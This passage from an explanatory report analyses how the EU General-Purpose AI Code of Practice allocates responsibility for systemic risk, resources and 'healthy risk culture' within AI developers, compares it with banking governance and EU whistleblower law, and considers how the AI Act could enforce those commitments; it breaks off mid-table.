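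The resemblance does not establish that Seoul was the cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, the last of them by four days, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of the UK's approach to AI regulation, notes that the pledge drew on all three. Legislators could have copied those companies directly. The EU was also drafting its Code in the months before the Paris summit, which gave developers another reason to prepare a framework, but not to publish it in the second week of February. Five companies released their first frameworks, and xAI its draft, within nine days of one another, and the Seoul deadline is by far the best explanation for that timing. The pledge turned a practice of three companies into one that lawmakers could treat as normal for the industry, though frameworks probably did not originate with it or need it to be adopted into law.

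The same defence does not work for paragraph VI. Publication had a deadline and a visible product, so METR could list the companies that had complied and the Midas Project could give grades. Paragraph VI's promise of roles and sufficient resources had neither, so a company could neglect it without any public list showing that it had.

When a voluntary promise is adopted into law, companies can also weaken their own version to the legal minimum. In its first framework, Microsoft committed to discussing possible improvements to the document every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval at which the EU Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks. In its change log, which Zhu quotes, Microsoft described the edit as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

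## Who must answer for risk under the EU Code of Practice?

The Seoul signatories promised roles and "sufficient resources" without specifying either. Fourteen months later, the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") supplied many of the details. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted its Safety and Security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy.

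The chapter is for providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (arithmetic steps). The drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

The chapter's ten Commitments state aims, and its numbered Measures set out what signatories will do. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define clear responsibilities for systemic risk (Measure 8.1), give appropriate resources to the people responsible (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). The first two Measures are mostly governance provisions, and Measure 8.1 is much more detailed than anything in the UK paper or the Seoul pledge.

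### How Measure 8.1 works

Signatories promise to define at least four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to spread them across five levels of the company, as suits its structure. The levels are the supervisory side of the management body (or another suitable independent body), the executive side of the management body, the operational teams and, "if available", internal assurance providers and external assurance providers.

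The *management body* is a company's governing organ, appointed under national law. Its executive function is to set strategy and manage the business from day to day, and its supervisory function is to oversee the executives' decisions. A German public company has a separate board for each function. A typical American company has a single board of directors, which supervises, while the officers it appoints do most of the managing. The drafters allowed for both designs, but their definition fits American companies less neatly. They gave "Head of Research" as an example of a member of the executive side, though heads of research at American companies often have no seat on the board. The drafters probably meant to include senior executives whether or not they are directors.

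A signatory is "presumed" to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it meets four conditions, one for each responsibility. A company with a different structure can still comply, but it has to justify that structure.

The conditions for this presumption apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks", so an official could argue that meeting them minimally is not enough for a very dangerous model. The presumption covers only the Measure, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act.

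### The four responsibilities

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Example posts or bodies | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk | Risk committee or audit committee of the board | Not specified |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Head of Research, Head of Product | Not specified |
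| Support and monitoring | Helps with those processes, monitors them and conducts risk assessments | Chief Risk Officer; Vice President, Safety & Security Framework | Not specified |
| Assurance | Gives grounds for confidence that the processes are adequate, or reports that they are not | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit, a sub-committee | The supervisory side of the management body, or another suitable independent body |

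The Code assigns *oversight* to a specific committee rather than the whole board, where risk can end up last on a long agenda. Banks have a similar body, the risk committee, which the Financial Stability Board describes as a specialised board committee that advises on the bank's appetite for risk and oversees how senior managers carry out its risk strategy. Signatories to the Code may use one or more "suitable independent bodies", such as councils, instead of a committee, but the glossary doesn't define "suitable" or "independent" for this purpose. A council of outside experts would probably qualify, but a council of the company's own executives should not, because its members would be overseeing themselves.

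*Ownership* of a risk belongs to the executives who run the activities that create it. The head of product, for example, is responsible for a product's dangers and can delay a launch or pay for a fix. If a separate safety department owned the risk, researchers could treat it as somebody else's problem. The executives assign narrower duties to the managers of particular research fields or products, who may divide them further in a complex company.

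Only *support and monitoring* comes with an explicit ban on combining jobs. The executive who does this work must not also be responsible for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. But the text does not prevent a chief risk officer from reporting to the head of research, who might then decide the officer's pay. This arrangement would defeat the purpose of the ban.

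*Assurance* is a check on the company's risk management as a whole. An auditor might examine whether staff ran the tests the company described and whether anyone followed up on bad results. Assurance is also the only responsibility for which the drafters specified who receives the findings, and a report that goes only to the chief executive does not meet the definition.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a paper intended to inform guidance on Commitment 8, considers internal audit as a way to fill this role. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies already use internal audit routinely. A company can outsource some or all of it, so a developer could hire outside auditors who understand model testing instead of building a new department.

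### Three lines of defence

The division closely resembles the *three lines of defence* model used in finance, although Commitment 8 does not use the name. PwC Legal's *ECB SSM revises its supervisory expectations on governance and risk culture* summarises how the European Central Bank describes the first two lines. The first is the business units that take risks and manage them day to day. The second is a risk management function that identifies, measures, monitors and reports risks independently of those units. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board.

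In the Code's terms, the first line is ownership, the second is support and monitoring, and the third is assurance. The board or independent body above them is responsible for oversight.

According to the European Central Bank, the first line can include legal, IT and other departments that do not deal with customers. A developer could apply the same idea to the team that stores its model weights. That team does not launch products, but it is well placed to manage the risk of theft.

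Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies use the model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He observed that it is not always clear whether researchers and engineers, the legal and compliance department or the governance team should manage AI risks. Where responsibility is unclear, each group can assume that another has dealt with a problem.

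The model also separates the owner of a risk from the person who vouches for how the company manages it. Suppose a head of product has promised a launch in June, and a test in May suggests the AI model can help people write malware. She may sincerely believe the test was badly designed, and she may be right. But if the board hears only from her, it cannot tell how much her wish to launch has influenced her judgement. Even an owner with no such motive has blind spots, because a team that didn't think of an attack when it designed the tests will probably miss it again when it reviews them.

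A second line does not always solve this problem. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department itself changed the model. An auditor who reports to the board has less reason to protect the risk department's work and might have questioned the change. The Code creates a similar need for a third line, because the chief risk officer's staff conduct risk assessments and should not be the only people to judge them.

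The Code does not make this separation complete. Its ban on combining jobs covers support and monitoring but not assurance, which it assigns to "a relevant party". Read literally, that wording would allow the head of research to fill the role. The Code's examples suggest a narrower meaning, since two of the three are senior audit posts. A recital also supports the narrower meaning, because in it signatories agree to interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

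### The simpler rule for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) can qualify for the presumption with fewer people:

- One member of the supervisory side of the management body may take the main responsibility for oversight, so the company needs no committee.
- At least one person on the executive side must support and monitor risk management. The drafters did not repeat the ban on combining jobs in this sentence, so a founder who also runs research could arguably do both.
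- The supervisory side may provide assurance by assessing the company's processes periodically, for example when it approves a review of the safety framework. The company needs no internal audit function.

The condition on ownership stays the same.

Under the Commission's definitions, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and an SMC fewer than 750. Each must also keep either its turnover or its assets below a set limit. A laboratory with 200 staff, billions of euros in investment and few sales could therefore train a model as dangerous as any rival's and still qualify as an SME, unless its ties to a larger company took it over the limits.

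The simpler rule is a reasonable concession to companies with few managers, but staff numbers are a poor guide to the risk from a model. The qualification "as appropriate for the systemic risks" also applies to small companies, which gives officials some basis for asking them to do more.

### People, money, information and computing power

In Measure 8.2, signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. These must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

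A safety team needs access to information because it cannot assess a model it does not know about. Signatories must manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, when the research group may be the only people who know what the model can do.

Safety teams need computing power because they have to run a model, often many thousands of times, to find out what it can do. The glossary's suggestions for making tests reliable include large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and versions of the model with stronger and weaker safeguards, which together quickly increase the computing power needed. Testers must also try to draw out abilities that a model does not show at first, which can require further training. This work uses the same kind of chips that the company needs to serve customers and train its next model. Without enough chips, even a well-staffed safety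 team would have to test less or wait.

The resources must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company may do this through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice.

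This improves on Seoul's undefined "sufficient", because an assessor can identify the tests a company needs to run and check whether the team had the means to run them. It still provides no figure. Comparing companies would help, but outsiders can seldom do so because developers do not routinely publish how much computing power their safety teams receive. The word "necessary" also lets a company argue against spending more than the purpose requires.

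### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret these provisions. The official catalogue lists the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, as the corporate author, with no individual authors. That department includes the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models.

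The study addresses how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise when implementing it. It covers all three Measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. Measure 8.1 is the most detailed of the three, and its detail raises questions such as which councils are "suitable" and which executives belong to the management body.

The study uses three common methods of legal interpretation. *Literal* interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, *systematic* interpretation considers the surrounding text and related law, and *teleological* interpretation looks to a provision's purpose. The study also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality, which limits a burden to what its aim justifies, and *effet utile*, which favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

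These methods can lead to different readings of Measure 8.2. Read literally, it commits signatories to having their management bodies "oversee the allocation of resources". A company could claim to have done this if its board reviewed the safety budget once a year, even if the budget was far too small. A systematic reading is stricter, because the opening words of Commitment 8 commit signatories to allocating appropriate resources. The purpose of the Measure and the principle of *effet utile* also support the stricter reading, since a board does not help to manage risk if it oversees the budget but lets the safety team run out of money. Proportionality would soften this requirement for a company whose models pose less risk.

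After the legal analysis, the study relates the three Measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then recommends implementation priorities for each Measure and gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 only. A checklist suits this Measure because it deals with committees and posts. An official could compare the checklist with a signatory's safety framework, which under Measure 1.1 must describe how the company has allocated responsibility for systemic risk.

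The priorities and the checklist are recommendations, so a signatory that misses an item has not necessarily broken its commitment. The study could still matter in a dispute, because signatories accept in the recitals that the chapter must be read in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". A study of the Code published under the department's name is not clearly such guidance, so it is safer to treat it as persuasive than as binding. A company that departs from the study's recommendations would still be wise to record its reasons.

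### One company, two arrangements

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, has a section on risk responsibility. A smaller hypothetical example is enough to show how a good arrangement differs from a bad one under Measure 8.1.

Northmere, an imaginary developer, has just trained a model with systemic risk. It has 800 staff, too many for the simpler rule to apply. Its board consists of the chief executive and six non-executive directors, and its executive team includes the heads of research and product.

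| Responsibility | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk committee of three non-executive directors | The executive team's weekly meeting |
| Ownership | Head of research for training, head of product for release, with named managers under each | The same |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer on the executive team, with 30 staff and no research or product duties | A vice president for safety on the executive team, who also runs part of model training |
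| Assurance | A head of internal audit, with help from an outside firm, who reports to the risk committee | An annual letter from the same vice president to the chief executive |

Arrangement A meets all four conditions if the audit work is good enough for the risks involved. It would also do well against the criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which include an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

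Arrangement B fails Measure 8.1 in two ways that do not depend on the presumption, even though it names someone for every responsibility and a senior executive leads Northmere's safety work. First, it gives no role to the supervisory side of the board, which is one of the levels signatories promise to include when they divide responsibility. Northmere could reply that signatories divide responsibilities only "as suitable" for their structure, but with six non-executive directors and no independent council this would be hard to defend. Second, the annual letter goes to the wrong person, since assurance must reach the supervisory side of the board or another independent body.

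The vice president's holding two jobs is less clearly a breach. Northmere loses the presumption because of it, but the ban on combining jobs appears only among the conditions for the presumption, so the company could argue that the Measure itself allows the combination. That argument would be weak, because the vice president would be monitoring work that she also directs.

The difference would matter when computing resources are short. Suppose that, three weeks before a launch, the safety staff want to run 500 test tasks ten times each on four versions of the model, 20,000 runs in all. The product group needs the same chips for customers and offers enough for 5,000 runs. Under arrangement A, the chief risk officer can take the shortfall to the risk committee, which can press for more chips, recommend a delay or accept fewer runs. Under arrangement B, the vice president has to weigh the tests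 against the needs of her own training group, and the non-executive directors may never hear about the shortfall.

Arrangement A does not guarantee a better decision. Commitment 8 gives neither the chief risk officer nor the committee a veto over a launch, and the committee could approve the 5,000 runs after a ten-minute discussion. But under Measure 10.1, signatories must track key risk management decisions and show the AI Office evidence of them on request. An official could then ask why a quarter of the planned runs was enough. The records would be less useful for showing whether the chief risk officer had felt free to object.

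## What does the EU Code mean by a healthy risk culture?

In Measure 8.3 of the EU Code, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The Measure is meant to address problems that meeting records seldom show, such as a chief risk officer who attends a launch meeting but can't object without harming her career. The chapter's glossary does not define "healthy risk culture", so its meaning depends on the rest of the Measure, which contains a second promise and seven examples.

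### Two promises in one sentence

In the first sentence of the Measure, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take "appropriate measures to ensure" that the people responsible for systemic risk "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to it.

The first promise covers the whole company, but it only requires the company to "promote" a healthy risk culture, not to achieve one. A company could try seriously, end up with a poor culture and still have kept the promise. To show a breach, an official would need evidence that the company had hardly tried or had worked against its own policy.

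The second promise is narrower because it covers only the people who hold the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1, such as the head of research and the chief risk officer. It is also firmer, because "ensure" is a stronger verb than "promote". If a head of product dismissed three bad test results in a row without giving reasons, an official could ask what the company had done about it.

"Reasoned" is fairly easy to apply, because an official can compare the reasons given for a decision with the evidence. "Balanced" is harder to apply, because the Code does not specify what people should weigh against systemic risk. It could mean giving fair weight to all the evidence, or weighing the danger of a model against the benefits of releasing it.

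Banking guidance offers some support for the second reading. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) expects a bank's staff to balance risk and reward appropriately. That makes sense for a bank, which makes money by taking risks and whose shareholders bear the first losses. A developer that releases a dangerous model would collect the reward, while the public would suffer most of the harm. INSAG's stricter definition of safety culture for nuclear plants gave safety issues "overriding priority".

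The recitals don't settle which reading is correct. In one, signatories agree to interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours the first reading. A company could support the second by citing another recital, in which signatories recognise the value of methods that reduce a risk while keeping a model's beneficial capabilities.

### Examples instead of requirements

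The rest of the Measure lists seven "examples of indicators", with "and/or" before the last one. This wording weakens every item. An indicator is a sign of a healthy culture, not a duty to act in a certain way. Because the items are only examples, a company may offer other signs instead. The "and/or" also lets it rely on one, several or all of the seven.

Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a provision requires. Measure 8.2 states that resources "will include" four named kinds, so a signatory has to provide all four. The same wording in Measure 8.3 would have made all seven of its items compulsory.

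Unlike Measure 8.1, Measure 8.3 has no presumption of compliance, so a signatory could produce evidence for all seven indicators and still face questions about whether it complies.

The examples carry some weight in a dispute. If a signatory dismissed an engineer for writing to the AI Office, an official could cite the dismissal as evidence that the company failed to promote a healthy risk culture, because the Code lists non-retaliation as a sign of one. The dismissal would not break a separate promise, since non-retaliation is only an example. The argument would be much weaker against a company that had only skipped its staff survey, because the company could point to the other six examples.

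Measure 8.3 is less specific than the chairs who led the drafting said Measures should be. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that Commitments could be general but Measures "should be specific", so that providers would clearly understand how to meet them.

Officials can at least ask for records, and a company should be able to show what it did to promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 10.1's record-keeping covers risk culture because the glossary counts governance steps under Commitments 7 to 10 as part of systemic risk mitigation. Officials can learn less about culture from records than from conversations, though. In the third draft, signatories also promised to answer the AI Office's questions in interviews on request, but in the final Commitment 10 they promise only documentation.

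The European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 treats both promises in Measure 8.3 as requirements but analyses them in less depth than Measure 8.1. That emphasis is reasonable if the study is meant to help companies assign posts, but what would breach Measure 8.3 is less clear.

### What the drafters took from banking

The closest match for Measure 8.3 outside AI is in finance. The FSB's 2014 guidance lists four indicators of a sound risk culture, and the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes three of them in the same order.

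| FSB, 2014 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | "setting the tone from the top" | "setting the tone for a healthy systemic risk culture from the top" |
| Accountability | Not in the sentence on culture | Not among the seven indicators |
| Effective communication and challenge | "allowing effective communication and challenge" | "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk" |
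| Incentives | "appropriate incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking" | "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff" |

The drafters cited the Institute of Internal Auditors for the three lines model but gave no source for the sentence on culture. The wording is too close to be a coincidence, but they may have borrowed it indirectly, because the European Banking Authority uses the same four headings in its guidelines on internal governance.

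Accountability is missing from the culture list in Measure 8.3, probably because the rest of Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for what. But under accountability, the FSB also expects clear consequences for employees who take risks outside the bank's policies, and Measure 8.3 has no equivalent.

The FSB told supervisors not to treat its indicators as a checklist, which is a good argument for the Code's loose wording. A company required to complete seven tasks may do so without making its engineers any more willing to speak up. But the FSB also told supervisors to consider the indicators together because they can learn little from any one alone, whereas the Code's "and/or" lets a signatory choose whichever one suits it.

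Loose wording is also less of a problem for a bank supervisor, who meets the directors regularly, reads board papers and returns the next year. The AI Office had much less capacity when the Code was published. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### Tone, challenge and incentives

The Code's one example of tone from the top is leaders clearly communicating the company's safety framework to staff. A company could prove this with emails, slides and recordings of staff meetings, but it could also nominally meet the example with a single message from the chief executive linking to the document. A decision in which the framework was costly to follow would be better evidence. If the chief executive postponed a profitable launch because the tests were incomplete, and told staff why, staff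 would learn more from that decision than from the message.

The indicator on challenge uses a weak verb, "allows". A company allows people to challenge decisions if it doesn't forbid them to, so an agenda item called "any objections?" at the end of each launch meeting might be enough. An assessor would learn more from minutes that record who objected, what answer they received and whether the decision changed, and from knowing how long staff had to read the test results before the meeting. Minutes without any objections could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to speak.

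Incentives are better documented, because companies write them into contracts. An assessor could read the bonus rules, find out who sets model testers' pay, and check whether the testers report to the manager whose product they are testing. A company could comply on paper by adding safety to a long list of performance goals. But if launching on time determines 60% of a manager's bonus and safety determines 5%, the manager still has more financial reason to prioritize the launch. Safety researchers who own shares in the company may also profit from an early launch.

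This indicator became less concrete between the second draft and the final text. The draft's examples of good incentives included "rewards for cautious behaviour and internal flagging of risks". An assessor could have asked a company to name someone it had rewarded for either. The final text replaces those rewards with the general aim of discouraging excessive risk-taking and encouraging unbiased assessment. However, it includes independence for the staff involved, which the draft's sentence on culture did not.

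### Surveys and reporting channels

Two of the indicators describe results. The first is that anonymous surveys "find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the safety framework. This comes closer to measuring culture than anything else in the Code. An assessor would need the survey questions, response rate, results by team and figures from earlier years.

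A company can make its survey results look good without falsifying anything. It writes the questions and chooses when to ask them, and the Code sets no minimum score. It can also report only the average. Suppose 95% of a developer's 1,000 employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. The other 50 could be spread across the company, or they could be the entire team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Results for each team would show which, but in a small team they might also reveal who gave which answer. Employees who distrust their employer may doubt that the survey is anonymous and say they are comfortable when they are not.

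The second result is that "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately". A log would be good evidence if it showed the date of each report, the company's response and what changed. The number of reports means little on its own, since there may be few because the company is careful or because staff are afraid to report, and many because staff trust the channel or because the company has many problems. A company could appear to achieve this result by counting minor complaints as use of the channel and closing serious ones with a note that management had considered them.

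The second draft was better suited to this because its potential performance indicators included records of AI-related whistleblower reports, sorted by type of concern, and of how long the company took to reply and to act. An official could have used these figures to compare companies, or to track one company over time. The chairs removed all performance indicators from the Code in the third draft. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, but the final Measure 8.3 does not require such records.

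### Notice of the policy and protection from retaliation

The sixth indicator is that the company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find. This is the easiest of the seven indicators to check, since a dated email and a web page are enough. It is also the easiest to satisfy without changing anything, even if the policy protects almost nobody, because the indicator doesn't specify what the policy must contain.

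The last indicator is "not retaliating in any form" against a person who publishes information about systemic risks or gives it to the authorities. This applies only if the person gained the information through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The Code lists forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment.

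This detail helps because a company rarely admits to punishing someone. A manager may give a whistleblower a poor rating and cite missed deadlines. A written ban on retaliation does not show whether this has happened, so an assessor would have to compare the person's ratings, pay and duties before and after the report, and check how the manager treated colleagues who also missed deadlines. The assessor would also need to check departure agreements, since a company can threaten legal action against people who have already left.

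The indicator has a significant gap because it covers people who publish information or take it to the authorities, but not people who raise a concern only inside the company. Most people with a concern probably start with a manager, and a company that punishes them then may never face an outside report. The indicators on challenge and reporting channels imply that staff should be able to speak safely, but neither mentions retaliation.

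### How the clause changed between drafts

Over eight months of drafting, risk culture gained a firmer place in the Code while protection for whistleblowers lost one.

| Version | Risk culture | Protection for people who report |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Not yet included | A provision on whistleblowing |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Signatories are "encouraged" to promote it | A separate commitment with six potential performance indicators |
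| Third draft, March 2025 | One of three parts of a commitment | A separate commitment not to retaliate |
| Final Code, July 2025 | A Measure with seven examples | Two of the seven examples |

Participants had until 28 November 2024 to comment on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), and they sent 354 submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December, according to the Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. In a note on the changes, the drafters said they had introduced voluntary measures in response to stakeholders who wanted stronger oversight, including a healthy risk culture.

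Stakeholders had also asked the drafters to restate the main duties in EU whistleblower law. They did so in Commitment 18 of the second draft, under which companies with more than 50 employees would set up reporting channels and protect people who used them. The drafters encouraged smaller companies to adopt a reduced version.

The third draft, which CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates to 11 March, was shorter and in one way stronger. It replaced the list of legal duties with signatories' own commitment not to retaliate against "any worker" who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or a national authority. A company that dismissed a worker for doing so would directly breach the commitment. Signatories would also tell workers at least once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

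In the final text, the drafters moved non-retaliation into the list of examples and widened it. It now protects "any person" rather than "any worker", covers publication as well as reports to the authorities, and names more forms of retaliation than the second draft did. The indicator therefore describes better protection than the third draft did, but signatories no longer promise to provide it. The yearly notice is now about the company's own policy instead of an official mailbox outside the company.

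The chairs and vice-chairs did not explain this change in their statement on the final chapter, where they wrote only generally of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One plausible reason is that the drafters did not want to duplicate EU law, which already dealt with retaliation. This has some support in a recital where signatories recognise that Measure 8.3 does not affect their duties under the whistleblower directive. In their statement, the drafters also called whistleblower protection an example of a remaining legal gap, which suggests that they were not satisfied with the law.

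Companies' views on these clauses are harder to establish than their views on other parts of the Code. The drafters summarised comments on the first draft without naming the commenters. They recorded complaints from providers about compulsory outside assessments, the publication of model reports and estimates of computing power. On risk culture and whistleblowing, they recorded requests for more detail and for flexibility about company structure, but no objection from providers to either.

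### What EU whistleblower law adds

Three of the seven indicators have a counterpart in binding law. Directive (EU) 2019/1937 requires each member state to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Counterpart in the directive |
|---|---|
| Reporting channels that staff use and the company acts on | Companies with 50 or more workers must set up confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months |
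| Yearly notice of the whistleblower policy | Companies must give clear information about how to report, but not every year |
| No retaliation | Member states must prohibit retaliation and penalise it |

The other four, on tone, challenge, incentives and surveys, have no counterpart in the directive.

The directive protects contractors, trainees, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. To be protected, they must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true and concerned a breach within the directive's scope. Unlike the Code's indicator, the directive also protects people who report only inside the company. If a whistleblower who has suffered a detriment goes to court, the employer must prove that it acted on justified grounds other than the report. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to remove these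 rights.

Article 87 has applied only since 2 August 2026, a year after the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began. During that year, the directive did not protect employees who reported only a breach of those duties. It might still have protected them if the same facts also involved a breach of, for example, data protection law.

Another difference is that the directive protects reports of *breaches*, while the Code's indicator covers information about *systemic risks*. Suppose an engineer believes that a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, although her employer has run every test it promised. She may not be able to identify a breach. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so she could argue that the company's safeguards are inadequate and therefore unlawful, but she would have to make that legal judgement before deciding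 whether it was safe to speak.

Going to the press is riskier still, because the directive protects it only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. The Code's indicator has no such conditions.

The directive protects employees who write to the AI Office on the same terms as those who write to a national authority. But its rules on how an authority must handle a report, including deadlines, are addressed to member states. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs therefore recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel with equivalent rights, including response times, anonymous communication and clarity about disclosing trade secrets. The office has since opened a whistleblower tool.

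Staff outside the EU have much weaker legal protection. Many leading developers have their headquarters and most of their researchers in the United States. The directive takes effect through the laws and courts of the member states, so if a Californian company dismisses an engineer in San Francisco, American law will usually apply. She can send information to the AI Office, but she cannot count on a European court to restore her job. The Code's indicator has no territorial limit and would cover her, since it refers to "any person" who worked for the signatory. Under the third draft, her employer would have committed directly not to retaliate against her.

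## How could the EU enforce a commitment on risk culture?

The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but not merely for breaking the voluntary Code. To fine a signatory for a poor risk culture, the Commission would have to connect Measure 8.3 to a duty in the Act, obtain evidence from inside the company and show that the company was at least negligent.

### From Article 55 to risk culture

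Article 55 of the Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, they must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents; and
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

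The article does not mention culture or governance, and only its duty to assess and mitigate risks is broad enough to include them. That duty covers risks, "including their sources", that may stem from a model's development, release or use, so it can apply to what happens inside a company before the model is released.

The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, offer some help. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law but do not derive new duties from them. *Recital 114* gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of the policies providers should use to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The part of *Recital 115* on providers' duties covers serious incidents and cybersecurity, not governance.

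The Code's glossary supplies the remaining link, because it counts the steps in Commitment 8 as "governance mitigations". An official could therefore argue as follows:

1. A provider must mitigate systemic risks (Article 55).
2. Governance processes are one way to mitigate them (Recital 114).
3. The steps in Commitment 8 are governance mitigations (the Code's glossary).
4. Promoting a healthy risk culture is one of those steps (Measure 8.3).
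5. A provider that does not promote one has therefore failed to mitigate systemic risks.

A company could dispute step 3 by pointing out that the drafters of a voluntary code cannot change the meaning of a law. But the Act does not define mitigation, so the glossary does not contradict it. A signatory that uses the Code to prove its compliance would also find it awkward to reject the Code's definitions. A better objection is that a healthy risk culture is not very specific, while lawmakers wrote in Recital 116 that codes should focus on "specific risk assessment and mitigation measures".

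Step 5 is the weakest. A provider has to mitigate systemic risks, but the Act does not require it to use every available method. A company whose engineers are afraid of their managers might still have excellent safeguards and a thorough outside evaluation. Officials would have to identify a systemic risk that the company had not adequately assessed or reduced, and explain how the company's culture contributed. The Code's list of possible risk sources would not help them much. It includes a model's capabilities, how the company releases the model and the level of human oversight, but not the developer's culture, although the list is not exhaustive.

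A poor risk culture is probably not a breach of Article 55 on its own, but it can cause one. If testers soften a bad result because they fear for their jobs, the company's evaluation is unsound and its risk assessment is wrong, and either could breach Article 55. Officials would then base their case on the faulty assessment and use the culture to explain how it happened and why the managers should have known.

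### What signing changes

Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signing affects how the provider shows that it complies.

Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a *harmonised standard*, a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that officials must start by assuming it obeys the parts of the law that the standard covers. Article 55 does not extend this presumption to codes. Article 56 allows the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but this does not make the code a harmonised standard. The presumption in Measure 8.1 does not extend to the Act either.

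A signatory therefore gets an agreed way to show compliance, but no immunity. In return, it makes commitments that go beyond the text of the Act, including the one on risk culture.

A provider that does not adhere to an approved code or comply with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, which can reject them as inadequate. Those means need not include a staff survey or a message from the chief executive about the safety framework. The Commission could use Recital 114 to justify questions about the provider's governance, but would have less basis for questions about the provider's culture.

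The Act does not explain what happens when a signatory follows most of the Code but neglects one Measure. The sensible reading is that the company can no longer use the Code as evidence on that point and must offer other evidence. This would be difficult for most Measures. If a company stopped hiring outside evaluators, for example, it would need another convincing way to test its models. It would be easier for Measure 8.3, because the company could argue that its other mitigations already keep the risk acceptable.

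Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. It therefore accepted the Measure on risk culture, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's documentation and copyright requirements, under a parallel rule in *Article 53* (Commission's edition).

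Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The Commission replied that non-signatories would have to show compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny.

Kaplan's complaint about scope has some force for Measure 8.3, since nothing in Article 55 suggests anonymous staff surveys. It is a weaker reason to expect lighter regulation, because Meta must still assess and mitigate the systemic risks of any model that the Act covers. By not signing the Code, Meta avoided promising a healthy risk culture but gave up the most convenient way to answer the Commission's questions about its compliance with the Act.

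### What reaches the AI Office without a request

An official who wants to know about a signatory's culture will first look at what the company has already sent.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What it could show about governance or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Measures 1.1 and 1.4) | Within five business days of the company confirming it or an update | Who holds each responsibility, and in outline what else the company does to mitigate risk |
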